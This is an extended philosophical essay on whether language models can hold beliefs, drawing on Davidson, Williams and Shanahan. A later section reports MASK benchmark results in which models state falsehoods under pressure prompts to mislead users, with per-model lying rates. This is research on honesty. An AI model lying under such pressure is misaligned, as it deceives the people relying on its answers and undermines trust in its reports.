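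Davidson later used triangulation to explain why a thought or word is about one thing rather than another. "The Second Person" (1992) gives the example of a dog that has learned to salivate when a bell rings. We say it is responding to the bell, but why not to the vibrating air near its ears, or to the stimulation of its nerves? The right stimulation would make it salivate even without a bell. The same question arises for a child who has learned to say "table" when there is a table in front of her. We say she is responding to tables because we naturally group tables together, as she does, and we also find her responses similar. If we draw one line from the child towards what causes her response and another from us towards what causes ours, they meet at the table.

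Davidson argues that without a second creature responding to the child, the question of what the child is responding to has no answer, not merely one that is hard to find. To think about tables, the child needs more than an observer. She must recognise that she and another person are responding to the same thing, and two people can know this about each other only if they communicate. They do not need a common language. Davidson says that if there were only two speakers in the world, one of Sherpa and one of English, they could still come to understand each other.

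Murphy's course page *Donald Davidson* illustrates the idea with two monkeys of an imaginary species that screams at lions. Each learns to react to the other's scream as it would to a lion, for example by climbing a tree. One day, in poor light, a lion appears and one monkey reacts as if the lion were a gazelle. The other monkey now has an example of a mistaken response, and the two might develop a way of responding to such mistakes. A lone monkey could make the same mistake and suffer for it, but on Davidson's view it could never think it had made a mistake.

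These monkeys also illustrate an objection from Roskies, because they triangulate by screaming and climbing, without anything like a full language. Roskies sees no reason why triangulation should require speech rather than some other joint activity. She also doubts that triangulation could give a creature the idea of an objective world. To use another creature as a second point of view, I must already take it to be part of the world outside me, so I already have the idea that triangulation was supposed to supply.

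### Three things "concept of belief" could mean

Roskies's main objection is that Davidson never makes clear how much someone must understand to have the concept of belief. She considers a robust, a deflationary and an intermediate reading.

On the robust reading, having the concept of belief means being able to ascribe false beliefs to other people and understanding what leads to them. In a typical psychological test of this ability, children hear a story in which a girl puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and someone moves the marble to a box. When the experimenter asks where the girl will look for it, most children under about four choose the box, where the marble is. But children of two or three say things like "I think the ball is under the bed", and it is hard to deny that they believe it. If they do, believing does not require the robust concept, and step 2 is false.

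Some psychologists think that the usual test is hard for young children only because it demands too much language and self-control. Onishi and Baillargeon (2005) used a nonverbal test and found signs that 15-month-old infants expect people to act on false beliefs. If infants that young have the robust concept, it does not depend on language, and step 3 is false rather than step 2. Roskies admits that later work may overturn this interpretation of the infant studies, but her objection does not depend on it. If infants lack the robust concept, the two-year-olds who can talk are still a problem for step 2.

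The deflationary reading requires only an understanding that the world can differ from how one takes it to be. This reading fits Davidson's remarks about surprise and objective truth better, but Roskies argues that infants and monkeys have this understanding without language. She cites an experiment in which Karen Wynn (1992) showed five-month-old infants a toy, hid it behind a screen, then added a second toy behind the screen. When Wynn lowered the screen, the infants looked longer if there was only one toy than if there were two. Wynn found the same with other sums and subtractions involving up to three toys. Monkeys also look longer when something violates their expectations. Roskies interprets this longer looking as surprise, and the infants do it more than a year before they learn to talk.

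Davidson could reply that looking longer is not surprise in his sense. The infants detected a mismatch between what they expected and what they saw, but a very simple process can do that. The program that pretrains a language model detects a mismatch whenever the model's prediction differs from the actual next token, and nobody would conclude from this alone that the model understands that beliefs can be false. Roskies adds that the infants let what they see override what they expected, but the program also treats the actual token as the correct one. The looking-time studies therefore do not establish that infants have even the deflationary concept. However, the more understanding surprise requires, the less plausible is Davidson's claim that a creature must be capable of surprise to believe anything.

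On the intermediate reading, a believer must be able to ascribe mental states that represent the world, either to itself or to others. Some animals seem able to do this in a limited way. Hare and colleagues (2000) found that low-ranking chimpanzees (Roskies calls them rhesus monkeys) approached food near a dominant male only when he could not see it. Ascribing *beliefs* to others is harder. Roskies finds no compelling evidence that animals can do it, and allows that it may require language. But she objects that Davidson gives no reason why a believer must be able to do it. Presumably a creature must be able to have beliefs before it can have beliefs about beliefs. So if having the concept of belief means being able to ascribe beliefs to others, Roskies has shown that step 2 lacks support, but not that either step is false.

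Roskies concludes that the argument seems convincing because it is easy to slide from one reading to another. Step 2 is plausible on the deflationary reading, which says that every believer has some sense that things may not be as they seem. Step 3 is plausible on the robust reading, which says that nobody could fully understand other people's false beliefs without language. But on these readings the two steps are about different abilities, and Davidson's conclusion follows only if they are about the same one.

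### Couto's sceptical reading

Couto (2022) argues that Davidson's critics have mistaken his conclusion. On her reading, he meant to show only that we could never confirm that creatures without language think, not to deny that they do. Suppose Fido wags his tail when his owner, the President of the United States, comes home. We could say Fido believes that his owner is home, that the President is home, or that the President is in the White House. Each belief would explain the wagging, and we cannot tell which is right. That is a reason not to ascribe any of them to Fido, but he may still have one.

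Couto's reading is charitable but hard to reconcile with what Davidson wrote. In another essay, Davidson says that "dogs do not have beliefs, or any other propositional attitudes". In his account of triangulation, he also explicitly rules out treating the problem as one of verification. Couto's reading requires thoughts that no interpreter could ever identify, which an interpretationist can hardly accept. In *Problems of Rationality* (2004), Davidson writes that "what we could not interpret is not thought". It follows that if nobody could ever interpret Fido, he has no thoughts for us to be ignorant of.

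### A machine that uses language

Step 5 says that animals lack language, but we cannot simply assume that a chatbot does. Davidson also thought that linguistic communication was sufficient for thought, so he would have to accept that a machine that really communicated had beliefs. In "Turing's Test", a 1990 essay reprinted in *Problems of Rationality*, he discussed how we could tell.

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a test in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. Davidson points out that even a pebble, which gives no answers, might score well if the interrogator took it for an especially truculent person. He therefore changes the test so that the interrogator questions a single object and must decide whether it thinks. If its answers are in good English and show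 knowledge of the world, someone's thinking must be responsible, but it may be the programmer's. The programmer may have known how the words relate to things and given the machine only the relations between words, and the interrogator cannot tell from the screen whether this is so.

Davidson did not object to Turing's reliance on outward evidence, but he thought the interrogator needed more of it and should be able to watch the object respond to things they can both perceive. The interrogator would also need information about the object's past. Davidson borrows an example from Hilary Putnam, in which someone learns the word "dog" from creatures that look exactly like dogs but are not dogs. When this person meets a real dog and says "That's a dog", they are mistaken, because by "dog" they mean the lookalikes. Similarly, a machine with sensors might print "That's a dog" whenever there is a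 dog in range. If it has never had experience of dogs, Davidson says, it can't mean *dog* by "dog", and there is no reason to think that it means anything.

Davidson's argument does not rule out thinking machines. Davidson says that if Daniel Dennett turned out to be made of silicon chips, he would not change his mind about Dennett's mental powers. An artefact could think if it resembled a person in important ways and had learned from its dealings with the world.

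One of Davidson's requirements is that a system must have much of the basic information that people have before anyone could interpret it as believing anything. He complained that a computer that can tell you when the Tuesday flight leaves Turin for London does not know what a flight is, where Turin is, or that Tuesday is a day of the week, though he accepted that programmers could in principle add all of this. Current language models come much closer to meeting this requirement than the computers he knew, since they can discuss flights, Turin and Tuesdays at length. If they still lack beliefs, a shortage of related information is unlikely to be the reason.

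The model's history is a bigger problem, at least if developers trained it only on text. Such a model is connected to dogs only through the people who wrote about them. People also learn about many things only by reading, and Davidson counts correspondence as a way of getting to know someone. But human readers already understand many words that they learned in the presence of dogs, tables and other people, and a text-only model learned no words that way. Shanahan also appeals to triangulation when discussing what such models lack.

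Post-training provides part of what is missing, because people's rankings shape the model's replies much as a teacher's rewards shape a child's use of "table". But the teacher and the child can both see the table, whereas the person ranking the replies and the text-only model share only text. A robot that learned words while handling objects alongside a person would come closer to Davidson's triangle. Davidson does not say how close is enough, and admits it is unclear exactly what kind of history is necessary.

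History may also matter less than Davidson thinks. Ludwig observes that when we check which concepts someone has, we look at what they can do now, not at how they learned to do it. The cog example is a reason to think that the past affects what a word means, but the person in the example still has beliefs, which are about cogs. An unusual history might therefore give a machine unusual beliefs without preventing it from having any. To show that the machine has none, Davidson would need to show that its history gives its words no meaning at all, and the cog example does not establish this.

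### Testing whether a model can tell belief from fact

Steps 2 and 3 also require a machine to have the concept of belief. Researchers can partly test for this by checking whether a model distinguishes what someone believes from what is true. *Belief in the Machine* (2024) reports such tests of models including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the KaBLE benchmark. The models were most accurate at verifying first-person claims to knowledge (92.1%) and plain assertions (91.2%). The phrase "I know" probably helped with the former, since it implies that what follows is true.

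The models did worse with false beliefs. When a user said "I believe that p" and p was false, they often treated the belief as an error to correct, without acknowledging that the user sincerely held it. Someone who wrongly believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia may still be right about what they believe. Davidson noticed the same contrast between belief and fact when he found no coin in his pocket.

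The results are weak evidence that the models lacked the concept of belief. Developers train chatbots to correct false statements, so a model might correct the user because of this training even if it could distinguish the belief from the fact. Newer models have also replaced those in the study, and the results don't show how they would perform. A good score would also be hard to interpret, because a model's training text contains many stories about people with false beliefs, and it might answer correctly by following the pattern of those stories. Davidson would add that typed answers alone cannot show that the model means anything by "believe".

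If Roskies is right about step 2, a bad score would not show that a model has no beliefs either. Most three-year-olds fail the standard false-belief test, but they can still believe that the ball is under the bed.

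## Williams's argument that a believer must be able to be insincere

Davidson complained that a computer that can give the time of a flight does not know what a flight is. Bernard Williams, in his essay "Deciding to Believe" (in *Problems of the Self*, 1973), grants that such a machine could know when an aircraft leaves. But he denies that it would believe this, because it could not choose to say something else. Vogt takes the link between belief and sincerity from this essay.

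The essay is mainly about whether people can decide what to believe. Williams argues that they cannot, since nobody could regard an opinion as a belief while knowing that they had adopted it at will, regardless of whether it was true. He discusses the machine earlier, when he asks what a belief is.

### Five marks of belief

Williams lists five features:

1. Beliefs aim at truth. A belief can be true or false, which a habit cannot be, and to believe that it is raining is to believe that this is true. Someone who says "I believe that it is raining" also implies that it is. This is why "I believe that it is raining, but it isn't" sounds absurd, while "Jones believes that it is raining, but it isn't" does not.
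2. The most direct expression of a belief is an assertion. Someone who believes that it is raining says "It is raining". "I believe that it is raining" is often a more guarded way of saying the same thing.
3. Asserting something is neither necessary nor sufficient for believing it. People never express most of their beliefs, and they can assert things they do not believe.
4. Beliefs can rest on evidence. People often believe one thing because they believe another, and Williams takes this "because" to be causal. Other beliefs come straight from perception.
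5. Beliefs help to explain actions. If a man walks firmly onto a bridge, we conclude that he believes it is safe, but only because we assume that he does not want to fall in the river.

The first mark, that beliefs can be true or false, is not unique to belief. *Doxastic Voluntarism, Pt. 1* (2011), a lecture handout, points out that what people imagine or suppose for the sake of argument can also be true or false, although imagining presumably does not aim at truth.

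Williams relies most on the point that people can assert what they do not believe, which shows that believing something cannot simply consist in saying yes to it. He instead treats belief as an inner state that a person's assertions may represent or misrepresent.

### The machine

Williams then imagines a machine with some of these features. It gathers information through sensors and derives some of its inner states from others by something like inference. It prints sentences and distinguishes those it puts forward as true from those it only supposes in the course of an argument. Both its sentences and the states behind them can be true or false.

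However, this machine cannot be insincere. Suppose it is in the state that normally makes it print "The plane leaves at nine", but it prints "The plane leaves at ten". Something must have gone wrong between the state and the printer, because the machine cannot try to mislead anyone. Williams therefore says that it has only "B-states", which fall well short of beliefs. It does not make assertions in the full sense either, because asserting involves deciding to say something that may or may not match what one believes.

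According to Williams, full-blown belief requires the ability to be insincere and to deliberately keep one's beliefs to oneself, both of which require a will. He leaves open the possibility that a machine could have beliefs. He says that we have not yet given the machine he discusses a way to be insincere, and that we might properly ascribe beliefs to some other machine. His argument therefore makes belief depend on a believer's capacities rather than its species.

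Williams credits the machine with knowledge but not belief, although philosophers often define knowledge as true belief held for good reasons. He thinks this definition comes from imagining an examiner who already has the right answer and wants to check whether someone else knows it. Usually we don't have the answer and want to find somebody who can tell us. In one of his examples, a woman having an affair runs in and tells her lover, "He knows." It would be absurd for the lover to object that the man only picked it up from the gossip next door. "He knows" means that he has found out, through a chain of information that starts somewhere near the facts. A machine could also be at the end of such a chain, and we could then ask it when the plane leaves.

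### A person who cannot lie

The argument has two premises:

1. Anything that has full-blown beliefs can decide to keep quiet about what it believes, or to say something else.
2. Williams's machine cannot do either.
3. So it has no full-blown beliefs.

The second premise is true because Williams describes the machine that way, so the argument depends on the first, which he supports by observing that assertion can be insincere. But even if believers in general can be insincere, it does not follow that every believer can. Similarly, adults can hide pain and actors can fake it, so crying is neither necessary nor sufficient for being in pain. Yet a newborn can be in pain without being able to hide or fake it.

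Imagine that Vera was born with a condition that makes her answer every question with what she takes to be the truth. She reads that her train leaves at 9.40 and sets out at 9.15. On the way, a colleague she dislikes asks which train she is catching. She wants to mislead him, but she tells him, and he joins her on the train. It would be very strange to say that Vera does not believe that the train leaves at 9.40. Her belief explains why she set out when she did and why the question annoyed her.

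A defender of Williams could reply that Vera still has a will. She would have lied if she could, while the machine has no wish to print anything other than what it prints. This is a reasonable reply, but it changes the requirement to having purposes of one's own, and someone can have those without being able to lie.

The thought experiment hides this difference because the machine lacks two of the five marks. It cannot be insincere, and it does nothing except print sentences, so its states have no other actions to explain. Williams says that the lack of insincerity is the essential reason for denying it beliefs, but he does not consider the two separately. Suppose the machine has wheels and delivers parcels. It registers that the north bridge is closed, takes the south bridge instead, and prints "The north bridge is closed" if anyone asks. It still cannot lie, but we can explain its detour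 as Williams explains the man's walking onto the bridge, by what it takes to be the case and where it is trying to go. Some people will still deny that it believes the bridge is closed, perhaps because delivering parcels is really its owner's project, just as the desire to destroy an aeroplane belonged to the people who built Davidson's missile. This objection is serious, but it too is about purposes rather than lying.

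Williams needs the machine to control the gap between its inner state and its speech, so that it says something false for a reason. A gap alone would not be enough. The original machine already has one kind of gap, because it can hold information that it never prints. A faulty relay that made one sentence in ten false would add another, but nobody would think that the relay had brought the machine any closer to having beliefs.

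Controlled falsehood is good evidence of belief. If a machine always prints whatever state it is in, we may suspect that the "state" is only a tendency to print a certain sentence. If it prints "ten" to mislead a rival but still gets its owner to the airport for nine, the state does something besides produce the sentence. The parcel machine provides the same kind of evidence without lying, because its information about the bridge affects its route. This suggests that insincerity is one way to show a belief, and that a believer need not be capable of it.

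Williams's later work also fits this view better. In *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), which Moran (2005) discusses in *Problems of Sincerity*, Williams treats saying what one believes as the natural response to a question, and speaking insincerely as a departure from it that needs a motive. He writes that "Sincerity at the most basic level is simply openness, a lack of inhibition." A small child who says whatever she thinks has this openness before she learns to hide anything. If she is already expressing beliefs, she has them before she can be insincere.

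### The rabbit and the machine

Williams allows that animals have beliefs, but only in a "somewhat impoverished sense". If a rabbit sees something like the mask of a fox and shows fear, we may say that it took the thing for a fox. But we do not know how to find out whether it thought there was a fox or merely a predator. Williams also discusses a dog whose master is the President of the United States, much like the one in Couto's example. We say that the dog took someone for his master, but not that he took him for the President, although both concepts involve a lot of knowledge about human society. Williams thinks we prefer "master" because it helps us explain much more of the dog's behaviour. Since we choose the concept to suit our explanation, the ascription is partly a matter of convention.

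This is close to Stich's problem with Fido and the bone, and it has nothing to do with insincerity. Williams adds in a footnote that an animal's lack of language does not by itself make its beliefs impoverished. But the rabbit cannot assert anything, so it cannot be insincere either. By the standard Williams applies to the machine, the rabbit also has something less than full-blown belief, so the two differ less than they first appear to. Williams is still willing to call the rabbit's state a belief, but not the machine's.

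He does not explain this difference, but his fifth mark suggests a reason. What the rabbit takes the mask to be, together with its interest in staying alive, explains why it runs away. Nothing the machine does calls for a similar explanation. Unlike the rabbit, however, the machine prints sentences, which at least appear to be in its own words. This is an advantage, since Williams says that we can describe a person's beliefs in the person's own concepts because we share a language and surroundings with them. If the machine still ranks below the rabbit, the most likely reason is that it does not act.

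### How MASK tests for lying

Unlike Williams's machine, current chatbots may give one answer to a factual question in a neutral setting and another when a false answer would be useful. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) compared such answers to measure lying separately from ordinary error.

Each of their 1,500 examples concerns a proposition that researchers can check, such as that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). For each example, people wrote a "pressure prompt" that puts the model in a realistic situation, such as drafting a press statement, where honesty conflicts with some other goal. The researchers record the model's response to this prompt. Separately, they ask it about the same proposition three times in a neutral way, and for yes-or-no propositions they add two related questions. If the neutral answers are consistent, the researchers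 count them as the model's belief. Otherwise, they record that it has no belief.

Another language model identifies the position the tested model takes in each reply, and a program compares the results. If the statement made under pressure contradicts the belief, it counts as a lie. A model that gets the poverty rate wrong in both settings is inaccurate but honest. When the researchers labelled 150 examples by hand, they agreed with the automatic procedure 86.4% of the time.

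Among ten leading models, Grok 2 lied most often and Claude 3.7 Sonnet least often. Repeating each pressure prompt ten times made a lie more likely to appear at least once:

| Model | Lied in a single run | Lied at least once in ten runs | Accurate beliefs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 2 | 63.0% | 71.2% | 72.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.5% | 67.4% | 71.6% |
| GPT-4o | 44.5% | 63.0% | 78.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.6% | 42.1% | 82.2% |

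Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87, where 1 is the maximum) but less honest (−0.60). Smaller models scored as more honest partly because they give inconsistent answers more often, and so have fewer beliefs to contradict. When Ren and colleagues left out the cases without a belief, the correlation between computing power and dishonesty weakened but did not disappear.

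Many later models do better. On Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which uses a private set of 500 examples, honesty scores range from about 42% to 96%, and Claude Sonnet 4 in its "thinking" mode scored 95.3%. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of results that Anthropic published, Claude Mythos Preview scored 95.4%. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports that the rate of lying on a modified version of the test fell from 43% for Grok 4 to 27% for Grok 4.20.

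On the leaderboard, "honesty" means only that a model did not lie, so evasive replies and cases without a consistent belief count as honest. Together these make up roughly 25–35% of each model's results. *Smarter Models Lie Less* criticises this measure because a model could improve its score by becoming more evasive or less consistent. Williams's argument gives another reason to separate the two kinds of result. Evasion under pressure might be the deliberate reticence that he requires of a believer, while inconsistency suggests that the model has no stable state to be reticent about.

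A high score also does not show that a model cannot be insincere. Williams requires only that a believer be *able* to say something it does not believe, and an honest person may rarely use that ability.

### Whether the models are really lying

It would be circular to argue from these results that chatbots lie, so they can be insincere, as Williams requires, and so they can have beliefs. Ren and colleagues define a lie as a statement that differs from the speaker's belief and that the speaker intends someone to accept as true. If a model has no beliefs, it cannot lie in this sense, as they acknowledge in an appendix. To get around this problem, their test defines the model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when it is not under pressure. This makes lying measurable, but a traditionalist will deny that such an answer expresses a belief, and the test cannot prove otherwise.

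Williams's B-states avoid the circularity, because we can ask whether a system has a B-state and decides to say something that conflicts with it without first settling whether the state is a belief. If it does, it can do what Williams's machine could not, and we have a reason to call the state a belief. xAI defines lying as "knowingly" making false statements that the speaker intends others to take as true. On Williams's account, a machine could know that a statement was false without already having beliefs.

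To use MASK in this way, we would need to know that the B-state is still present while the model writes the false answer. A reader of the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #49*, a newsletter issue about the benchmark, objected that capable models may just be accurate by default and good at taking on whatever role the prompt implies. If so, a model playing a press officer may not be withholding anything.

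Ren and colleagues have some evidence on this point. After GPT-4o had replied to a pressure prompt, they asked it a follow-up question meant to take it out of its role. In the cases their test had classed as honest or dishonest, GPT-4o's reports of whether it had lied matched the test's result 83.6% of the time. The correct information was therefore usually still available after a false answer. But GPT-4o may have judged its earlier answer afresh, as it could judge anyone else's, without having registered the truth when it gave that answer. The benchmark also includes cases, 27% of its private set, where the prompt supplies the relevant facts. For these, the researchers ask no neutral questions and assume that the model believes what it has read.

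We would also need to know that the model *decides* to say something false. The pressure prompts describe situations where a false answer would probably mislead someone, but the researchers do not check whether the model intends to mislead. Shanahan doubts that a bare model has communicative intentions at all. According to Scale Labs, 15–25% of the prompts in most categories, and around half of those in the disinformation category, also ask for the falsehood outright.

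Moran describes a student who faces a similar request. The student is asked in an exam for the causes of the American Civil War, and he outlines the account from the lectures, though he does not find it convincing. Moran says the student speaks insincerely but deceives nobody, since the teacher only wants to know whether he has understood the lectures. If Moran is right, a model could be insincere without meaning to deceive. But the student has his own view of the war and chooses not to give it, and MASK does not show whether a model makes such a choice.

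A traditionalist can therefore say that MASK has found two tendencies, one to answer neutral questions accurately and another to produce the text that a press officer would want. Calling that text a lie assumes a speaker who knows better, which is the point in dispute. A follower of Williams could add that the only purposes involved are those of the people who wrote the prompts. However, the traditionalist can no longer use Williams's machine as a model of a chatbot, because a chatbot's false answers under pressure are not breakdowns. The case against chatbot belief must now rest on the claim that chatbots lack a will, and that claim needs its own argument.

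An opponent will say that we judge people's sincerity from the same kind of evidence. If a press officer gives us one poverty figure in private and another in a statement, and later admits that the second was wrong, we conclude that he believed the first all along. An ascriptionist will conclude the same about the model if no other explanation of its answers is as good. Role-playing is a serious rival explanation, but it may also require an inner state. An actor improvising the part of a liar usually has to keep track of the truth to avoid saying it. A model that has learned what press officers typically write might manage without keeping track of the truth, and we cannot tell by comparing its answers whether it is doing so.

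## Shanahan's argument about large language models

In "Talking About Large Language Models", Shanahan argues that we should hesitate to say that a simple chatbot believes anything, because it cannot check its words against the facts the way a person can. A press officer who gives out a false poverty figure, for example, can look up the true one. The argument does not depend on whether the chatbot can lie.

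Shanahan first circulated the paper in December 2022, and *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine, published it in February 2024. Most of the systems he discusses date from around 2022. In November 2024 he added a short note because some readers had misunderstood the paper.

### What a prompt asks

Suppose someone gives a model the words "The first person to walk on the Moon was" and it continues with "Neil Armstrong". Shanahan thinks that, in an important sense, the user asked which words are most likely to come next, given how words are distributed in the vast body of public English text, rather than who first walked on the Moon. "Neil Armstrong" is a good answer to both questions.

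Consider two more prompts. Given "Twinkle, twinkle", the model returns "little star", and given "After the ring was destroyed, Frodo Baggins returned to", it returns "the Shire". For us, these answers relate to truth in different ways. Armstrong's walk really happened, while Frodo's return is a fact only within Tolkien's story. "Little star" is hardly about anything, and the only fact involved is that the words occur in the rhyme. But in all three cases the bare model does the same thing. It estimates what text comes next. That task description doesn't distinguish history from fiction, even if a model has to learn the difference to predict well.

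Shanahan argues that post-training only slightly changes the question a user is asking the model. His example is a politician, Boris Frump, whom half the country adores and the other half despises. Given the words "Boris Frump is a", a base model might be equally likely to continue with a compliment or a crude insult. After training on people's ratings, it might say "a well-known politician". The user is now asking which words are likely to come next *and* would please the raters. This was a fair description of post-training in 2022, but it fits less well now that developers also reward correct answers in mathematics and code, regardless of whether people like them.

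The word "really" is important in these examples and easy to misread. Shanahan explains in a footnote that asking whether something "really" has beliefs means asking whether we would still want to use the word "belief" once we knew more about how the thing works, and does not assume a deep metaphysical fact. Most of us no longer want to say that the phone thinks we're in the car park once someone asks whether we mean it.

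### Bob and BOT

Shanahan imagines Alice asking her friend Bob which country is south of Rwanda. "I think it's Burundi," he says. Bob is often wrong about such things, so she also asks BOT, a question-answering system built on an LLM, and gets the same answer. Alice could naturally say that both Bob and BOT knew. Shanahan asks whether "knew" means the same thing in the two cases.

Bob understands that Alice is asking, and that his answer will affect what she believes. After many years together, he also knows what interests her and what she thinks of him. He answers because he wants to tell her something she wants to know. If she doubts him, he can check his answer against some standard outside himself by going to look, consulting a website or a book, asking someone who knows, thinking the matter through, or arguing about it with friends.

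BOT arrives at its answer differently. Its bare model would not reliably follow a question with an answer, because the two seldom appear side by side in ordinary prose. They do in plays and film scripts, so BOT's developers place hidden text in the form of a script before Alice's question. The text introduces a conversation between a user and a clever, knowledgeable AI agent, and gives two sample questions with their answers, one about 2 + 2 and one about Einstein's birthplace. The model continues this script, and the most likely next line is that Burundi is south of Rwanda. Shanahan concludes that BOT does not intend to tell Alice anything and does not know that a person is there.

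The comparison conflates two differences between Bob and BOT, only one of which bears directly on belief. Bob's wish to inform Alice explains why he *tells* her about Burundi, but he would believe that Burundi is south of Rwanda even if nobody had ever asked him. If BOT lacks that belief, it must be because BOT, unlike Bob, cannot check what it says against something outside itself.

### The argument in two stages

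Shanahan considers the bare model first and then the whole chatbot. The argument about the bare model goes roughly like this:

1. At bottom, a bare model only predicts which tokens are likely to follow a sequence.
2. Knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" is different from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda.
3. Some of the sequences that the model predicts state facts, but only the people who ask the questions, or who wrote the training text, treat those sequences as true or false.
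4. So to say that the bare model knows or believes that Burundi is south of Rwanda is a category mistake.

A category mistake applies a word to the wrong kind of thing, as when someone asks how much Tuesday weighs. Shanahan supports the second step by returning to the nursery rhyme. Someone can know that "little" is likely to follow "Twinkle, twinkle", but not *that twinkle twinkle little*, because those words do not form a statement.

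This shows that the two kinds of knowledge are distinct, but not that a system with the first must lack the second, since one way to predict what geographers will write is to know some geography. Shanahan considers a version of this objection, that training might have produced inner mechanisms that deserve to be called beliefs. Shanahan replies that a bare model, whatever is inside it, cannot check its words against anything outside its text and has no other speakers to agree with. We can say that it *encodes* knowledge, as an encyclopedia does, but saying that it *knows* something is a figure of speech, as in "Wikipedia knew that Burundi was south of Rwanda".

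Shanahan gives a simpler reason for the same conclusion in the 2024 note, arguing that the idea of belief is bound up with behaviour and that a bare model does nothing on its own. The note is also milder in tone, calling talk of a bare model's beliefs "misleading" and too far from the ordinary use of the word. Many ascriptionists could accept this, because something that does nothing has no behaviour for them to explain. A dispositionalist might point out that Ana still believes you wrote the paper when she is asleep, because of what she would do if someone woke her, and that a bare model would also do things if someone ran it. But what it did then would be part of a larger system's behaviour, and Shanahan calls the bare model "hardly an interesting case" by comparison.

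With the whole chatbot, there is no category mistake. It does something, so the claim that it has beliefs at least makes sense. For a simple system like BOT, however, Shanahan thinks the claim is false in the full sense of "belief", for these reasons:

1. Nothing has beliefs about the world we share unless it can revise them appropriately in the light of evidence from that world.
2. A simple chatbot's only contact with the world is the text that its users type.
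3. Exchanging text with users is not enough to make its words answerable to the world.
4. So a simple chatbot has no beliefs about the world in the full sense.

Shanahan acknowledges that his argument resembles Davidson's. But Davidson asked what any creature needs to believe something, whereas Shanahan's argument is about what has to be true of a system before the *sentences* it produces can express its beliefs, so it has no implications for dogs.

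The third premise is the most doubtful. Suppose that Alice tells BOT it is wrong and that the country to the south is Tanzania. BOT may change its answer, so it does respond to something like evidence. It should keep its original answer, because Tanzania is to the east, but it cannot look at a map. It can only compare what Alice has typed with what its model learned in training, and perhaps notice that her claim conflicts with other writing about the region. Bob would be in much the same position if he and Alice were arguing in a car without a map or a phone, except that he could check when they got home.

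### Language games and the pot of water

Shanahan borrows a term from Ludwig Wittgenstein when he writes that BOT "cannot participate fully in the human language game of truth". In the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein imagined a builder who calls out "Slab!" and an assistant who brings one. He called such a combination of words and activity a language game. Understanding "slab" in this game means being able to play a part in the game, so someone who could only repeat the word would not understand it.

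The language game of truth consists of the things people do with words like "true" and "false". They report what they have seen, doubt one another, go and check, and take back what they said. BOT, a simple chatbot, can do some of this, such as answering a question or apologising for an error, but it cannot go and check. In Shanahan's example from the 2024 note, one person asks another to see whether a pot is full or empty, and the other walks over, looks in, and comes back with the answer. Shanahan regards such scenes, in which someone finds something out by dealing with the world and then acts and speaks differently, as the original home of the word "belief".

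A *form of life*, another of Wittgenstein's terms, is the shared way of living that gives language games their purpose. Builders ask for slabs because people need shelter, and someone asks about the pot because they want to cook. In the paper's conclusion, Shanahan says that a shared form of life underlies the understanding and trust between people, and that we share none with a chatbot. If Bob says that the pot is full, Alice has a good idea of how he found out and how he might have got it wrong. She cannot rely on such familiarity with BOT, which may be better than any person at one task and oddly bad at the next.

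Other followers of Wittgenstein go further. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) considers world models, inner models of how the world works, which some AI researchers hope will give machines what LLMs lack. The paper calls a world model "a representation without a practice" whose significance depends entirely on how people interpret and use it. It therefore argues that making the representation richer will never bring a machine closer to meaning anything. This is persuasive for a model that only stores information for somebody else to use, but less so for a robot that looks into the pot, finds it empty and fills it, because the robot itself uses the information. Excluding the robot would require an explanation of what else a practice involves. Shanahan does not try to exclude it in advance.

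### Believing what one has only read

Most people who believe that Burundi is south of Rwanda have never been to either country. They learned it from an atlas or a website, and when Shanahan's Alice wants to confirm it, she looks it up in Wikipedia. If learning from text is enough for Alice to have this belief, it is unclear why it would not be enough for BOT.

Shanahan answers that the argument concerns what must be in place before we can ascribe any beliefs at all, not any specific belief. Alice need not have checked for herself where Burundi is, but she constantly revises her views about pots, trains and other people by dealing with them, and she can bring the same habits to what she reads. She knows what it is for one place to be south of another and that websites can be wrong. BOT has only text, so it lacks the background needed for anything it acquires from text to count as a belief.

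This is a good answer to the objection as it stands, but it leaves unclear whether the background must consist of present abilities or past experience. Suppose that Tomas, after an accident, can no longer see, hear or move, and communicates only through a device that turns text into signals to his brain and back. He cannot go and look at a pot. He still believes that Burundi is south of Rwanda, and if a friend writes that the election is over, he will believe that too. If Tomas has beliefs because he once learned to speak among people and things, then past experience matters, and the argument faces Ludwig's objection to Davidson, that we judge what someone understands by what they can do now.

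In some passages, Shanahan appeals to whether a system can consult the world, and in others to whether it learned language by talking to people while doing things with them. Perhaps either is enough for belief. Tomas would then qualify because of how he learned language, and a machine might qualify because it can consult the world. BOT would still meet neither condition.

The argument also applies only to beliefs about the world we share. Shanahan thinks it is harder to settle whether LLM-based systems can *reason*, because logic does not depend on what the premises are about. If all squirgles are splonky and Gilfred is a squirgle, then Gilfred is splonky, and we can know this without examining a squirgle. Mathematics seems similar. If a text-only chatbot says that 91 is prime, then works out that it is 7 × 13 and withdraws the claim, it has corrected itself by a standard that does not require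 eyes or hands. Denying that it has mathematical beliefs would therefore take a different argument. Goldstein and Levinstein resist even the argument about the external world. They set out to refute three sceptical challenges, one of which is to explain how a system that receives only text could understand prompts about that world.

### Why the label "traditionalist" fits badly

In Vogt's slides, the traditionalist says that AIs "simply aren't the kind of thing that has beliefs" because, as Shanahan describes them, LLMs are mathematical models of how tokens are distributed in human text. This fairly summarizes the first stage of Shanahan's argument, which is about the bare model. But Shanahan says that the chatbot as a whole is the kind of thing that could have beliefs. He argues that a simple chatbot does not have them, but he explicitly leaves open that others might.

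Shanahan does not restrict belief to humans either. In the 2024 note, he places the word's natural home in "living, behaving, active human beings (and other animals)". That includes Vogt's hunting cat but excludes BOT, because BOT cannot go and look, as the cat can.

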